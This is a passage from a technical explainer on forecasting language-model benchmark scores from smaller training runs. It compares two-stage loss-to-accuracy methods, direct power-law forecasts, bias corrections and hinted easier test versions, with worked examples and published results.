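| Do small models with equal target scores differ on the proxy by more than the noise across seeds? | They don't, or the order has no relation to their order at a larger size |
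| Over at least ten separate pairs of options, how often does the better proxy score go with the better target score? | Fewer than eight times in ten |
| Do all options fall on one curve from proxy to target? | The gaps between curves are as large as the differences the developer needs to detect |
| On multiple-choice tasks, does the margin over the best wrong answer improve along with correct probability? | Correct probability rises and the margin falls |
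| If the proxy is loss on a text, does a second text give the same ranking? | The ranking changes |
| Will anyone fine-tune the model before reporting the target? | Yes, and the developer measured the proxy only on base models |
| Does the curve predict the largest models left out of the fit? | The errors all fall on one side |
| Does the proxy's first choice beat a middling one on the target by about as much as predicted? | Most of the predicted gain is missing |

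## Translating a proxy forecast into the target metric

A developer who has found a proxy that passes these tests can forecast it for the large model, but still has to convert the forecast to the target metric. A predicted loss of 0.74 bits-per-byte means little to someone who wants to know the model's MMLU score. A two-stage forecast therefore uses two fitted formulas. The first, called the *loss law* below, is a scaling law that predicts the loss on the right answers from the size of the training run. The second, the *accuracy curve*, converts that loss to accuracy.

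The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models used this method in 2024 to forecast accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Bhagia and colleagues adopted the Llama 3 developers' shape for the accuracy curve and applied the method to eight benchmarks. They also applied it to models that, like most recent ones, are trained on far more text than the amount that minimizes loss for the compute used.

### The loss law

For each benchmark, Bhagia and colleagues fit the formula

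L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss on the right answers in bits-per-byte, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The first term is the part of the loss that a larger model would remove, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. The second term does the same for training data, with β setting the speed. E is the irreducible loss.

A law with compute as its only input is simpler, but it works only if every model has about the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The ladder models were trained on between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter, and the 7-billion-parameter target was trained on about 570. A law with separate terms for parameters and tokens lets the forecaster extrapolate each by a different amount.

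Bhagia and colleagues estimated five constants from sixteen points, one for each ladder model. They averaged each model's loss over its last five checkpoints to reduce noise, then chose the constants that minimized the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and measured values. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a single outlying run can't dominate the fit.

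### The accuracy curve

The second formula is the S-shaped curve that Magnusson and colleagues later used for ranking corpora:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

If a is positive, k must be negative, because accuracy falls as loss rises. Then b is the floor, where a weak model with high loss sits, and a + b is the ceiling, which a very strong model reaches when its loss is near zero. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and the absolute value of k determines how steep the curve is.

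This fit has far more data to use, because every checkpoint of every ladder model has both a loss and an accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 checkpoints. They dropped the first 10% of each run as too noisy and smoothed the rest with a moving average over five checkpoints. They also added an artificial point with a loss of zero and an accuracy of 100%, because on some benchmarks the ladder models are too weak to show where the curve levels off. Without that point, the fitted curve could level off at an absurd accuracy.

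The fit treats a checkpoint from the middle of a long run as equivalent to a finished smaller model with the same loss. This was a good approximation on the ladder, where the points from all the models fell close to a single curve for each benchmark, with average errors of 0.4% to 2.6%.

### One forecast worked through

Suppose the loss law for a four-option benchmark has A = 50, B = 100, α = β = 0.25 and E = 0.5, and the accuracy curve has a = 0.75, b = 0.25, k = −6 and L₀ = 0.8. These constants are invented, but the model sizes are close to real ones.

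| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the ladder | 190 million | 3.8 billion | 0.426 | 0.403 | 1.329 | 28% |
| Largest in the ladder | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.904 | 51% |
| Target | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 0.173 | 0.071 | 0.744 | 69% |

For the target, the forecaster adds the two terms to E and gets a loss of 0.744. The exponent in the accuracy curve is then 6 × (0.744 − 0.8), or −0.34, and the accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−0.34)), or 68.8%. If the true loss were 3% higher, at 0.766, the same curve would give an accuracy of 66.3%.

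Both formulas extrapolate here, because no ladder model has a loss below 0.904 or an accuracy above 51%. The forecaster therefore has to trust both the predicted loss and the shape of the curve between 51% and 69% accuracy. The artificial point helps constrain the curve in that range, but it is an assumption about a perfect model rather than a measurement.

### The forecasts for two large models

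Bhagia and colleagues got the following results, in percent, with a ladder that used about 1% of the two target models' compute. PIQA tests physical common sense, and Social IQa tests understanding of social situations.

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
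| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

On the first four benchmarks, every forecast was within about 2 points of the actual score. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, and on the two ARC benchmarks it was close to 10. The benchmarks with large errors were often ones where scores fluctuated between neighboring checkpoints. Bhagia and colleagues had left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because the ladder models' scores did not improve steadily with size. The results therefore cover only benchmarks where a forecast looked possible from the start.

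The forecasts were much more accurate for the gap between the two models than for their individual scores. The ARC-Challenge forecasts were 10.4 and 11.1 points too low, so the forecast gain from the larger model was off by only 0.7 points. Across all benchmarks, the forecast gain was off by at most 2 points. A developer could therefore have used even the ARC-Challenge forecasts as a rough guide to whether the 13B model was worth its extra cost.

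Bhagia and colleagues also put the 7B model's measured loss into the accuracy curve, which separates the errors of the two formulas. The middle column below is calculated from the relative errors they report.

| Benchmark | Actual accuracy | Curve with measured loss | Curve with forecast loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9 | 57.2 | 51.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 49.4 | 45.3 | 44.2 |
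| Social IQa | 59.9 | 62.7 | 58.7 |

On ARC-Challenge, the curve's prediction was 4.7 points too low even with the correct loss, and overestimating the loss lowered it by another 5.7 points. On OpenBookQA, nearly all of the error came from the curve, so a better loss forecast would hardly have helped.

Social IQa is one of the four successes, but the two formulas were off by 2.8 and 4.0 points in opposite directions, which left a final error of only 1.2 points. A forecaster has no reason to expect the errors to cancel like this for the next model, and so should check the loss and the curve separately before trusting an accurate final number.

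### One loss or many

Bhagia and colleagues tried other inputs to the accuracy curve, including loss on ordinary text and measures that take the wrong answers into account. For some benchmarks, one of these worked better, but the loss on the right answers worked best for MMLU.

A single loss may be too little information for a benchmark that draws on several skills. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, therefore fit accuracy to the losses on many texts at once:

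Acc(L) = C + A / (1 + e^(k·L + B))

Here L is a list of losses, k is a list of weights, and k·L is the sum of each loss times its weight. The other constants again set the floor, height and position of the curve. The paper reports low errors on all 14 benchmarks tried, but an accurate fit required more than 200 texts.

Li and colleagues fit the accuracy curve first, which fixes the weights, and then treat k·L as one loss. This avoids extrapolating 200 losses separately, which would take many constants. They fit a law for how k·L depends on model size and the mixture of training data, and use it to choose a mixture for the larger model. The models in the fit had up to 7 billion parameters, with 150 million active per token, while the target model had 55 billion, with 1.2 billion active. The chosen mixture gave better average benchmark scores than mixtures from earlier methods, and the search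 used less than half as much compute.

The extra losses add a risk because nearly all losses fall together over a training run, so checkpoints from one run contain little evidence about how much weight each text should get. A curve can fit those checkpoints very well and still predict poorly for a data mixture that lowers some losses and raises others. Tests of the curve should therefore hold out whole mixtures, not just random checkpoints.

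### How a small error in the loss grows

How much an error in the loss matters depends on where the large model lands on the accuracy curve. The slope of the curve at a given accuracy is

slope = |k| × (Acc − b) × (a + b − Acc) / a

and the error in accuracy is roughly the slope times the error in the loss. For a benchmark of generated answers, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, this reduces to |k| × Acc × (1 − Acc).

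If the steepness is 15 and the loss forecast is off by 0.02 bits-per-byte, the error in forecast accuracy depends on the slope. At 50% accuracy, the slope is 15 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 3.75, and the forecast misses by about 7.5 points. At 5% accuracy, the slope is 0.71 and the miss is about 1.4 points. The smaller miss can be just as serious, because it is more than a quarter of a 5% score, while 7.5 points is 15% of a 50% score.

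To forecast a score near 50% to within 2 points on this curve, the developer needs to forecast the loss to within about 0.005 bits-per-byte, or 1% for a model at 0.5 bits-per-byte. Bhagia and colleagues' loss forecasts were off by an average of 5.2% for the 7B model and 6.6% for the 13B model. Errors that large would have put score forecasts on a curve this steep off by far more than 2 points.

The curve has errors too, in addition to those in the loss. If the two are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so typical errors of 7.5 and 3 points combine to about 8.1 points. If both formulas miss in the same direction, as on ARC, the errors add. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* argues for direct forecasts and cites this compounding as a weakness of the two-stage method.

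The confidence intervals that fitting software prints for a loss forecast assume that the formula is exactly right and that runs scatter around it in the same way at every size. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* tested these intervals in a simulation based on a public family of models, and the standard 95% intervals had a joint coverage of only 61% at scales beyond the fit. Joint coverage requires all the intervals to contain the true value at once, so it is a stricter test than 95% coverage for each. Even so, a developer who uses the accuracy curve to convert such an interval into scores will probably get a range that is too narrow.

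### Why converting the average forecast gives a biased score

Even a loss forecast with no bias at all can produce a biased accuracy forecast, because the accuracy curve bends. The effect is easiest to see on the scale of log odds, or logits:

logit = ln(Acc / (1 − Acc))

On a curve from 0 to 100%, the logit is a linear function of the loss. Suppose a forecaster thinks logits of −1 and −3 are equally likely for the large model. With a steepness of 15, the corresponding losses are only 0.13 bits per byte apart.

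| | Logit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower loss | −1 | 26.9% |
| Higher loss | −3 | 4.7% |
| Average of the two accuracies | | 15.8% |
| Accuracy at the average logit | −2 | 11.9% |

A forecaster who converts the average loss will get 11.9%, although the average of the possible scores is 15.8%. In the lower half of the curve, accuracy rises more when the loss is below the forecast than it falls when the loss is above it by the same amount. The converted forecast is therefore too low for a benchmark that the large model has only begun to solve. The bias reverses in the upper half, where logits of 1 and 3 give an average accuracy of 84.2%, while a logit of 2 gives 88.1%. There is no bias at the midpoint.

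The 11.9% is still useful as the median accuracy, which the model is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Converting the median loss gives the median accuracy because accuracy always falls as loss rises. The mean is the better forecast when many forecasts are judged by their average squared error. Forecasters should state which of the two they are publishing, since here they differ by a third.

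The statistician Naihua Duan published a simple correction in 1983, known as the smearing estimate. It suits any regression on a transformed scale, such as a prediction of the logarithm of someone's medical costs that an insurer wants in dollars. For a two-stage forecast, the steps are:

1. Fit the loss law and record the residual of each run, which is its measured loss minus its fitted loss.
2. Forecast the large model's loss, then add each residual to it in turn. This gives a list of losses that the large model might plausibly have.
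3. Convert every loss on the list to accuracy.
4. Average the accuracies.

In symbols, with L̂ for the forecast loss and r₁ to rₙ for the residuals,

forecast accuracy = (1/n) × Σ Acc(L̂ + rᵢ)

Suppose the forecast loss corresponds to a logit of −2, the steepness is 15, and the residuals are −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.10. The corresponding accuracies are 37.8%, 22.3%, 11.9%, 6.0% and 2.9%, which average 16.2%. This method doesn't assume that the errors are normally distributed, because it uses the residuals as the error distribution.

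The method assumes that the new error will resemble the old ones, which is usually false for an extrapolation. Bhagia and colleagues' loss laws fitted the ladder models to within 0.2% to 1.2% but missed the large models by 5% or more, so smearing with the small residuals would barely have changed the forecasts. Errors from rehearsals are a better choice. In a rehearsal, the developer leaves out the largest ladder models, refits the law, and records its errors on them. If these errors mostly have the same sign, adding them to the forecast loss also corrects some of that bias, which ordinary residuals can't do because they average about zero.

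Practice forecasts within a ladder of models extrapolate over a smaller range of compute than the real forecast. A ladder that spans a factor of 100 in compute can't be used to test an extrapolation over a factor of 300.

### Delphi's loss forecast

Marin predicted the loss of the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on about 630 billion tokens, with an error of 0.2%. It fitted the loss law to runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about a three-hundredth of that model's compute.

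*Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasting methods on the seven Delphi runs above the range of the fit (three at 10²¹ FLOPs, three at 10²² and one at 10²³). Marin's forecasts missed by an average of 0.018 nats. A standard loss law with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted to 81 of the smaller runs, missed by 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. Marin's lower error seems to have come partly from how it built and fitted its law, so a developer with an equally good ladder might not get the same accuracy from an off-the-shelf formula.

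*Meta Models* adds a correction to the standard law. A general-purpose model for tabular data learns the law's typical errors from the smaller runs and predicts its error for each larger run. This correction cut the average error to 0.009 nats, but the error at 10²³ FLOPs was 0.032 nats, five or six times the error at the two smaller budgets. The average can hide the error that the developer cares about most, because six of the seven runs it covers are at least ten times smaller than the target.

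These comparisons use loss on general text. For benchmarks, Marin needs a different loss law for each task, and an accurate law for one task doesn't guarantee an accurate law for another. Loss averaged over millions of tokens from many sources is also much steadier than bits-per-byte on a few hundred math solutions.

### Delphi's benchmark forecasts and the retest

*About Delphi* describes how Marin forecasts MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores for the larger Delphi models. The proxy is the log probability of the answer options for MMLU, and bits-per-byte for HumanEval and GSM8K. Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOPs score near chance on the benchmarks themselves, so Marin can't use their scores to fit the curve that converts the proxy to accuracy. It fits the curve to a pool of outside models instead. The models it evaluates alongside Delphi include members of the Qwen 3, Llama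 and OLMo 2 families.

In November 2026 van Adrichem and colleagues retested this procedure on GSM8K. They used ten Delphi models, one per compute budget, and measured bits-per-byte on the benchmark's worked solutions. Their two formulas were

bits-per-byte = L∞ + A × 10^(−αC)

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₁ × bits-per-byte + b₀)))

where C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. They fitted the formulas to the smallest models in the ladder, starting with a few and adding larger ones, and forecast the accuracy of the largest each time.

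The ladder models alone provided almost no examples of rising accuracy for fitting the accuracy curve, so the forecast was 16 to 24 points too low. Adding more of the ladder to the fit didn't help. A direct forecast fails on this ladder for the same reason, and using a smooth proxy only moves the problem to the formula that converts the proxy into accuracy.

Van Adrichem and colleagues then added the eleven outside models that Marin had used. These models score higher on GSM8K than the largest Delphi model, so they show where accuracy rises, and the curve fitted well. The forecasts were still poor when the researchers left many of the larger Delphi models out of the fit, because the predicted bits-per-byte was slightly wrong and the conversion to accuracy magnified the error.

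The largest Delphi model scores about 26%, where the slope of a curve from 0 to 100% is about three-quarters of its maximum. If the steepness were 15, an error of 0.01 bits-per-byte would move the forecast by nearly 3 points, which is over a tenth of the score. Developers are most likely to want a forecast just as a model begins to solve a benchmark, and the curve is already steep by then.

Measurement differences can be this large. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared their bits-per-byte values with Marin's for the same ten models and found that they differed by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at worst, because of small differences in the prompts and the choice of problems. At 0.5 bits-per-byte, a 2% difference is 0.01. A forecaster should therefore measure the ladder and the outside models with the same code, rather than take one set of values from someone else's publication.

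Using outside models also assumes that they fall on the same curve as the ladder models. A family trained on a lot of synthetic math might solve more problems than Delphi at the same bits-per-byte, or it might predict the benchmark's style of solution unusually well without solving more problems. Hu and colleagues' errors were four times larger on unfamiliar model families, which is a reason to take these possibilities seriously. A rough test is to fit the curve without one family, predict that family's scores from its measured loss, and repeat for each family in the pool.

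This method is harder for frontier developers to use because they may be training a model stronger than any public base model. In that case, they can't use outside models to see how accuracy rises to the level they want to forecast. Their own earlier models may score above the benchmark's floor, which would let them fit the lower part of the curve, but they must still assume the shape of the upper part. The method is better suited to a group that is catching up, as Marin was on GSM8K.

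It also worked badly for released families of post-trained models. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted bits-per-byte to the number of parameters in four such families, leaving out the largest model of each. For three families, the estimated irreducible loss was zero, the lowest value the fit allowed. That would mean a large enough model could predict someone else's solutions with certainty, so the few models in each family evidently weren't enough to estimate the irreducible loss.

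### Two ways to fit the link in weather forecasting

Meteorologists faced the same problem decades earlier. A numerical weather model predicts quantities such as pressure, wind and humidity over a grid, but the public wants to know tomorrow's minimum temperature at a particular airport. Forecasters therefore fit a statistical relationship between the large-scale quantities and the local one. American meteorologists developed two ways to do this, *perfect prog* in the late 1950s and *model output statistics* in the early 1970s.

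In perfect prog, short for "perfect prognosis", forecasters fit the relation between the observed state of the atmosphere and the observed temperature at the airport on the same days. To make a forecast, they put the weather model's predictions into that relation as if those predictions were perfect. In model output statistics, forecasters instead relate the airport's observed temperatures to what the weather model had predicted for those days. If the model always predicts air that is too humid a day ahead, the fitted relation accounts for that error.

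Two-stage benchmark forecasts nearly always use the perfect prognosis ("perfect prog") method. For example, Bhagia and colleagues and Marin fit a curve relating accuracy to measured loss, then use it to convert a predicted loss into a predicted accuracy.

| | Perfect prog | Model output statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Losses used to fit the accuracy curve | Measured | Forecast in advance from smaller runs |
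| Data required | Any models or checkpoints with a loss and an accuracy | Past runs with a saved loss forecast, made from about the same distance |
| If loss forecasts are usually too high | The accuracy forecast will be too low | The curve shifts to compensate |
| If loss forecasts are unreliable | The curve stays as steep as ever | The curve becomes flatter |
| If the developer changes how it forecasts loss | The curve can stay | The developer must refit the curve |

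When loss forecasts are unreliable, the curve that maps them to accuracy should be flatter. Suppose the true curve has a steepness of 15 and true losses scatter around the forecast losses with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits-per-byte. The average accuracy at each forecast loss then follows a curve with a steepness of only about 11. At a loss where perfect prog would forecast 11.9% accuracy, the flatter curve gives about 19%. Smearing is meant to recover this average, and model output statistics produces it without a separate correction. Temperature forecasts made with model output statistics drift toward the seasonal normal at longer lead times, because the weather model's predictions become less informative.

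An archive of past forecasts paired with outcomes is harder to build for AI models than for weather. A weather service makes forecasts every day and learns the outcomes within a week or two, so it soon collects thousands of pairs if its model stays the same. An AI developer may complete one or two large training runs a year, often with a new recipe each time. The developer can get some pairs from a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size, by forecasting each run's loss from the smaller runs. These pairs help only on benchmarks where the larger runs in the ladder score above the floor. On GSM8K, nearly every pair from the Delphi ladder would match a forecast loss with an accuracy of about zero.

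A developer in that position can correct the loss forecast separately from fitting the accuracy curve. Loss has no floor, so the developer can test loss forecasts on ladder models of any size and measure how far and in which direction they tend to miss. The developer then subtracts the average miss from the large model's forecast loss and spreads the result by the misses' deviations from that average, as in smearing. The accuracy curve is still fitted to measured losses, including those of stronger outside models where available. This method corrects bias in the loss forecast, but it can't correct an accuracy curve that is wrong for the developer's own models. On OpenBookQA, the curve was 4.1 points too low even with the measured loss, so the method would have left most of the 5.2-point error.

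## Forecasting the target metric itself, directly or on easier versions of the test

A developer can avoid errors in the accuracy curve by forecasting the target metric directly. The developer also doesn't have to find a proxy, which is hard for some benchmarks. For example, a programming task accepts any program that passes its tests, so the probability a model gives to one reference program only roughly indicates whether the model can write a working one. A direct forecast also needs only scores, not token probabilities.

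Accuracy averaged over thousands of questions can rise smoothly with compute even when the score on each question changes abruptly. This weakens the usual objection that accuracy is too irregular to extrapolate, since Schaeffer and colleagues measured its relation to compute one question at a time.

### A power law for accuracy

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and looked for a simple formula that would predict their scores on twelve benchmarks. For multiple-choice tests they first correct the score for guessing:

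Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that guesses gets a Q of 0, a perfect model gets 1, and a model that scores 62.5% on four-option questions gets 0.5. For generated answers, chance is zero and Q is just the accuracy. The formula is then

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is compute, the logarithm is natural, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line:

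log(−log Q) = log A − α log C

A forecaster can fit this line by ordinary linear regression and extend it.

Scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag follow an S shape, speeding up first and slowing down later. A power law for accuracy itself would not match this, because it would rise fastest at the start and then slow down. The formula for −log Q does give Q an S shape, and on a logarithmic compute axis Q rises fastest where it equals 1/e, or about 37%.

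The constants that Krajewski and colleagues print appear to be on a transformed scale. Converted back, α for GSM8K is about 0.37, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 0.42.

| Compute (FLOPs) | −log Q | GSM8K accuracy on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 10.2 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁰ | 4.3 | 1.3% |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 | 16% |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 46% |
| 10²³ (beyond the largest model) | 0.33 | 72% |

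The top rows show why the method needs models that score clearly above the floor. A model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would almost certainly score zero on any test of ordinary length, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. When scores are just above zero, the logarithm magnifies noise. Measuring 1% instead of 2% changes −log Q by 0.69, while measuring 50% instead of 51% changes it by only 0.02. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fit the formula only to runs that score at least 5 points above chance.

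### Why the logarithm is not a proxy

Bits-per-byte and −log Q both turn a bent curve into a smoother one, but only bits-per-byte is a proxy metric. Anyone who knows −log Q can calculate the accuracy exactly:

accuracy = chance + (1 − chance) × e^(−A / C^α)

This conversion is arithmetic, so it has no constants to estimate and still holds for a new corpus or a larger model. The target metric stays the same throughout. The logarithm only makes the trend easier to extend. Because the conversion is arithmetic, it adds no information about the small models beyond their scores, as van Adrichem and colleagues' Proposition 1 implies.

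Forecasting the negative logarithm of accuracy is equivalent to forecasting accuracy only if the forecaster averages over problems before taking the logarithm. Suppose one model solves two problems with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another solves each with a probability of 0.5. Both have an accuracy of 50%, so the negative logarithm is 0.69 for each model. But if the forecaster takes the negative logarithm for each problem and then averages, the results are 1.20 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. That average doesn't determine accuracy, so it is a proxy. OpenAI extrapolated a mean log pass rate of this kind when it forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval.

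### The comparison with two-stage forecasts

Krajewski and colleagues fitted several formulas to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, all with about 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The "flexible formula" below also predicts the target metric directly, but has six constants instead of two.

| Method | Mean error on larger runs, in points | R² on the runs used in the fit |
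|---|---|---|
| Direct, power law for −log Q | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| Direct, flexible formula | 2.0 | 0.993 |
| Two-stage, straight line from loss to accuracy | 4.4 | 0.943 |
| Two-stage, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy | 4.7 | 0.974 |

The paper describes these errors as averages over all benchmarks, but its results for each benchmark average 2.0 and 2.5 points for the same two direct formulas, not 1.5 and 2.0. The smaller figures match the averages over five of the twelve benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag). So the comparison with two-stage forecasts seems to cover only those five tests, which are all multiple-choice. The direct forecasts were less accurate on tests that require generated answers. The power law missed by 5.6 points on GSM8K. It missed by only 1.5 points on LBPP, a set of programming tasks, but that was 13% of the score.

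Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage errors to compounding between the two formulas. They add that the two-stage curves often fit the smaller runs better but still extrapolated worse. The averages in the table contradict the claim about fit, since both two-stage methods had the lower R² on the smaller runs. Compounding may still be the cause, but a badly shaped curve would produce the same result. Feeding the large models' measured loss into the accuracy curve, as Bhagia and colleagues did, would have distinguished these two explanations.

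The extrapolation is also short. Ten runs with about 20 tokens per parameter lie above the cut-off, four of them by less than a factor of two. Bhagia and colleagues, whose direct forecasts missed by more than 30 points, were predicting a model with about 80 times the compute of the largest in their ladder and nearly three times as many tokens per parameter. The two results can therefore both be right. A reasonable curve that starts from models well above chance is unlikely to be far off over a factor of six, but the weak models in a ladder may fit many curves that give very different forecasts over a factor of 80.

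The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 no longer includes the claim that direct forecasts extrapolate better than two-stage forecasts. It still claims that a formula with two constants predicts accuracy at up to 6.7 times the compute. This remaining claim has the stronger evidence, though removing the other from the abstract doesn't amount to retracting it. A developer planning a run five times larger than the last one has good reason to try a direct forecast, but much less reason to conclude that proxies are a mistake.

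### When a direct forecast can be trusted

Scores on the twelve benchmarks rose smoothly for models trained on one mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series on C4, which is only web text, math and code scores stayed near chance, and only eight benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance. Most of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined did not improve smoothly, so the developer has to check each benchmark with the training recipe being used.

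The training data also affects how much compute a model needs to score above the floor. At 10²² FLOPs, the fitted curve for Apple's mixture gives a GSM8K accuracy of about 46%, while Delphi models are only just rising above the floor. The math in Apple's mixture is a likely reason, although the two series differ in other ways. GSM8K may therefore become predictable at a different amount of compute when the training recipe changes.

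Two extensions make the formula more widely usable. If the models differ in their ratio of tokens to parameters, the forecaster can use separate terms for each:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

This fit missed by 1.8 points on average for runs with more compute or a higher ratio of tokens to parameters than the runs it included. If a benchmark contains wrong or ambiguous answers, no model will reach 100%, so the forecaster can add a constant E to the right-hand side, which caps Q at e^(−E). On HellaSwag, the fitted ceiling was 0.91 and the error fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. On WebQS, a set of factual questions, the fitted ceiling was 0.51, which Krajewski and colleagues think is unlikely to be right. A ceiling is worth fitting only when some models have come close to it, and the models tested on WebQS were too weak to show where scores level off.

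### Measuring small models on easier versions

None of this helps when nearly all the small models score near chance. On GSM8K, dropping runs that score less than 5 points above chance would remove almost all of the Delphi ladder. Van Adrichem and colleagues keep those runs and make the test easier. They define a hint level H, with the original test at H = 0, and raise H in one of three ways.

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3 the model sees the first 30% and has to finish the problem.
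- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some words hidden at random. At H = 0.3 the model sees 30% of the words.
- **Logit mixing** lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logit to the small model's own.

Suppose a small model gives the right next token a logit of 0 and a wrong one a logit of 2, while the teacher gives them 4 and 0. With no hint, the small model picks the right token 12% of the time. At H = 0.5 the combined logits are equal, so it picks the right token 50% of the time, and at H = 1 this rises to 88%.

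For the first two methods, the researchers remove the final answer from the solution so that the model can't simply copy it.

Accuracy now depends on both compute and help, and one formula covers both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ is again the standard S-shaped curve, L and A set its lower and upper limits, and F is the floor. The forecaster estimates all six constants from the small models at every hint level, then sets H to zero and C to the large model's value to get the forecast for the original test.

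The useful part is the ratio β₂/β₁, which converts help into an equivalent increase in compute. If β₁ is 1.5, β₂ is 6, and accuracy can range from 0 to 100%, then giving the model a quarter of a solution raises accuracy as much as using ten times the compute.

| Compute (FLOPs) | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.3% | 26% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.3% | 26% | 61% |
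| 10²¹ | 1.7% | 7.3% | 26% | 61% | 88% |
| 10²³ (forecast) | 26% | | | | |

A forecaster with only the H = 0 column has three scores close to zero. Because such scores are noisy, a curve that reaches 5% at 10²³ may fit them about as well as one that reaches 80%. The other columns show how fast accuracy climbs with compute once it is well above zero. A model at 10²⁰ scores 26% when given three-quarters of the solution. Three tenfold increases in compute would make up for removing that help, so a 10²³ model should score 26% without it.

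The forecast depends on the exchange rate staying constant down to H = 0. If the last quarter of a solution helps much more than the first, or strong models make better use of hints than weak ones, the forecast will be wrong. Van Adrichem and colleagues checked this by drawing lines of equal accuracy on a plot of compute against hint level. The lines were roughly straight and parallel, most clearly with logit mixing, but those for masking on the Delphi ladder bent near the floor.

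Converting loss to accuracy requires models that already solve some problems. Scores on problems with hints are also a proxy, but forecasters can convert them using results from weak models alone.

### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

For the Delphi ladder, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the worked solution in its context. A surface fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' ordinary scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding every model up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. The S-shaped curve predicted too high a score when fitted to just the three smallest models.

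Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the hinted forecast with nine cut-offs for which models to include in the fit. The average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, when the largest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target model's compute.

They also tested four families of released models on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, and averaged a truncation forecast and a masking forecast. On AIME, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100%, but it scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models missed by 3.0 points. Across all families and benchmarks, including Delphi, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

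Direct forecasting is less weak than the 21 points suggest, because the main tests include only families in which some models score zero and others don't, and an ordinary curve performs worst on those families. Someone following Krajewski and colleagues' rule would have declined to make many of these forecasts. Hints are therefore more useful for making forecasts where there were none than for replacing good direct forecasts.

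The forecast scores also already existed. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how accuracy varied across whole families of models, including the largest. A forecast registered before the large run, like Marin's forecast of Delphi's loss, would be a harder test.

### What hints require

Every problem needs a correct solution with legible steps. GSM8K includes these solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, van Adrichem and colleagues had frontier models write ten solutions per problem, and they dropped any Humanity's Last Exam question for which they could not get a correct one. The 176 questions they kept are therefore ones a current model can solve. This seriously limits forecasts of when models will first do something nobody can yet demonstrate.

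An easier version of the test is also useful for forecasting only if the small models can use the help it gives. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% on GSM8K even when the prompt contained the entire solution except the answer. When forecasts on this ladder extrapolated by more than a factor of ten, those from masking alone were much too low and those from truncation alone were much too high. Their average did well because the errors cancelled, which may not happen on another ladder.

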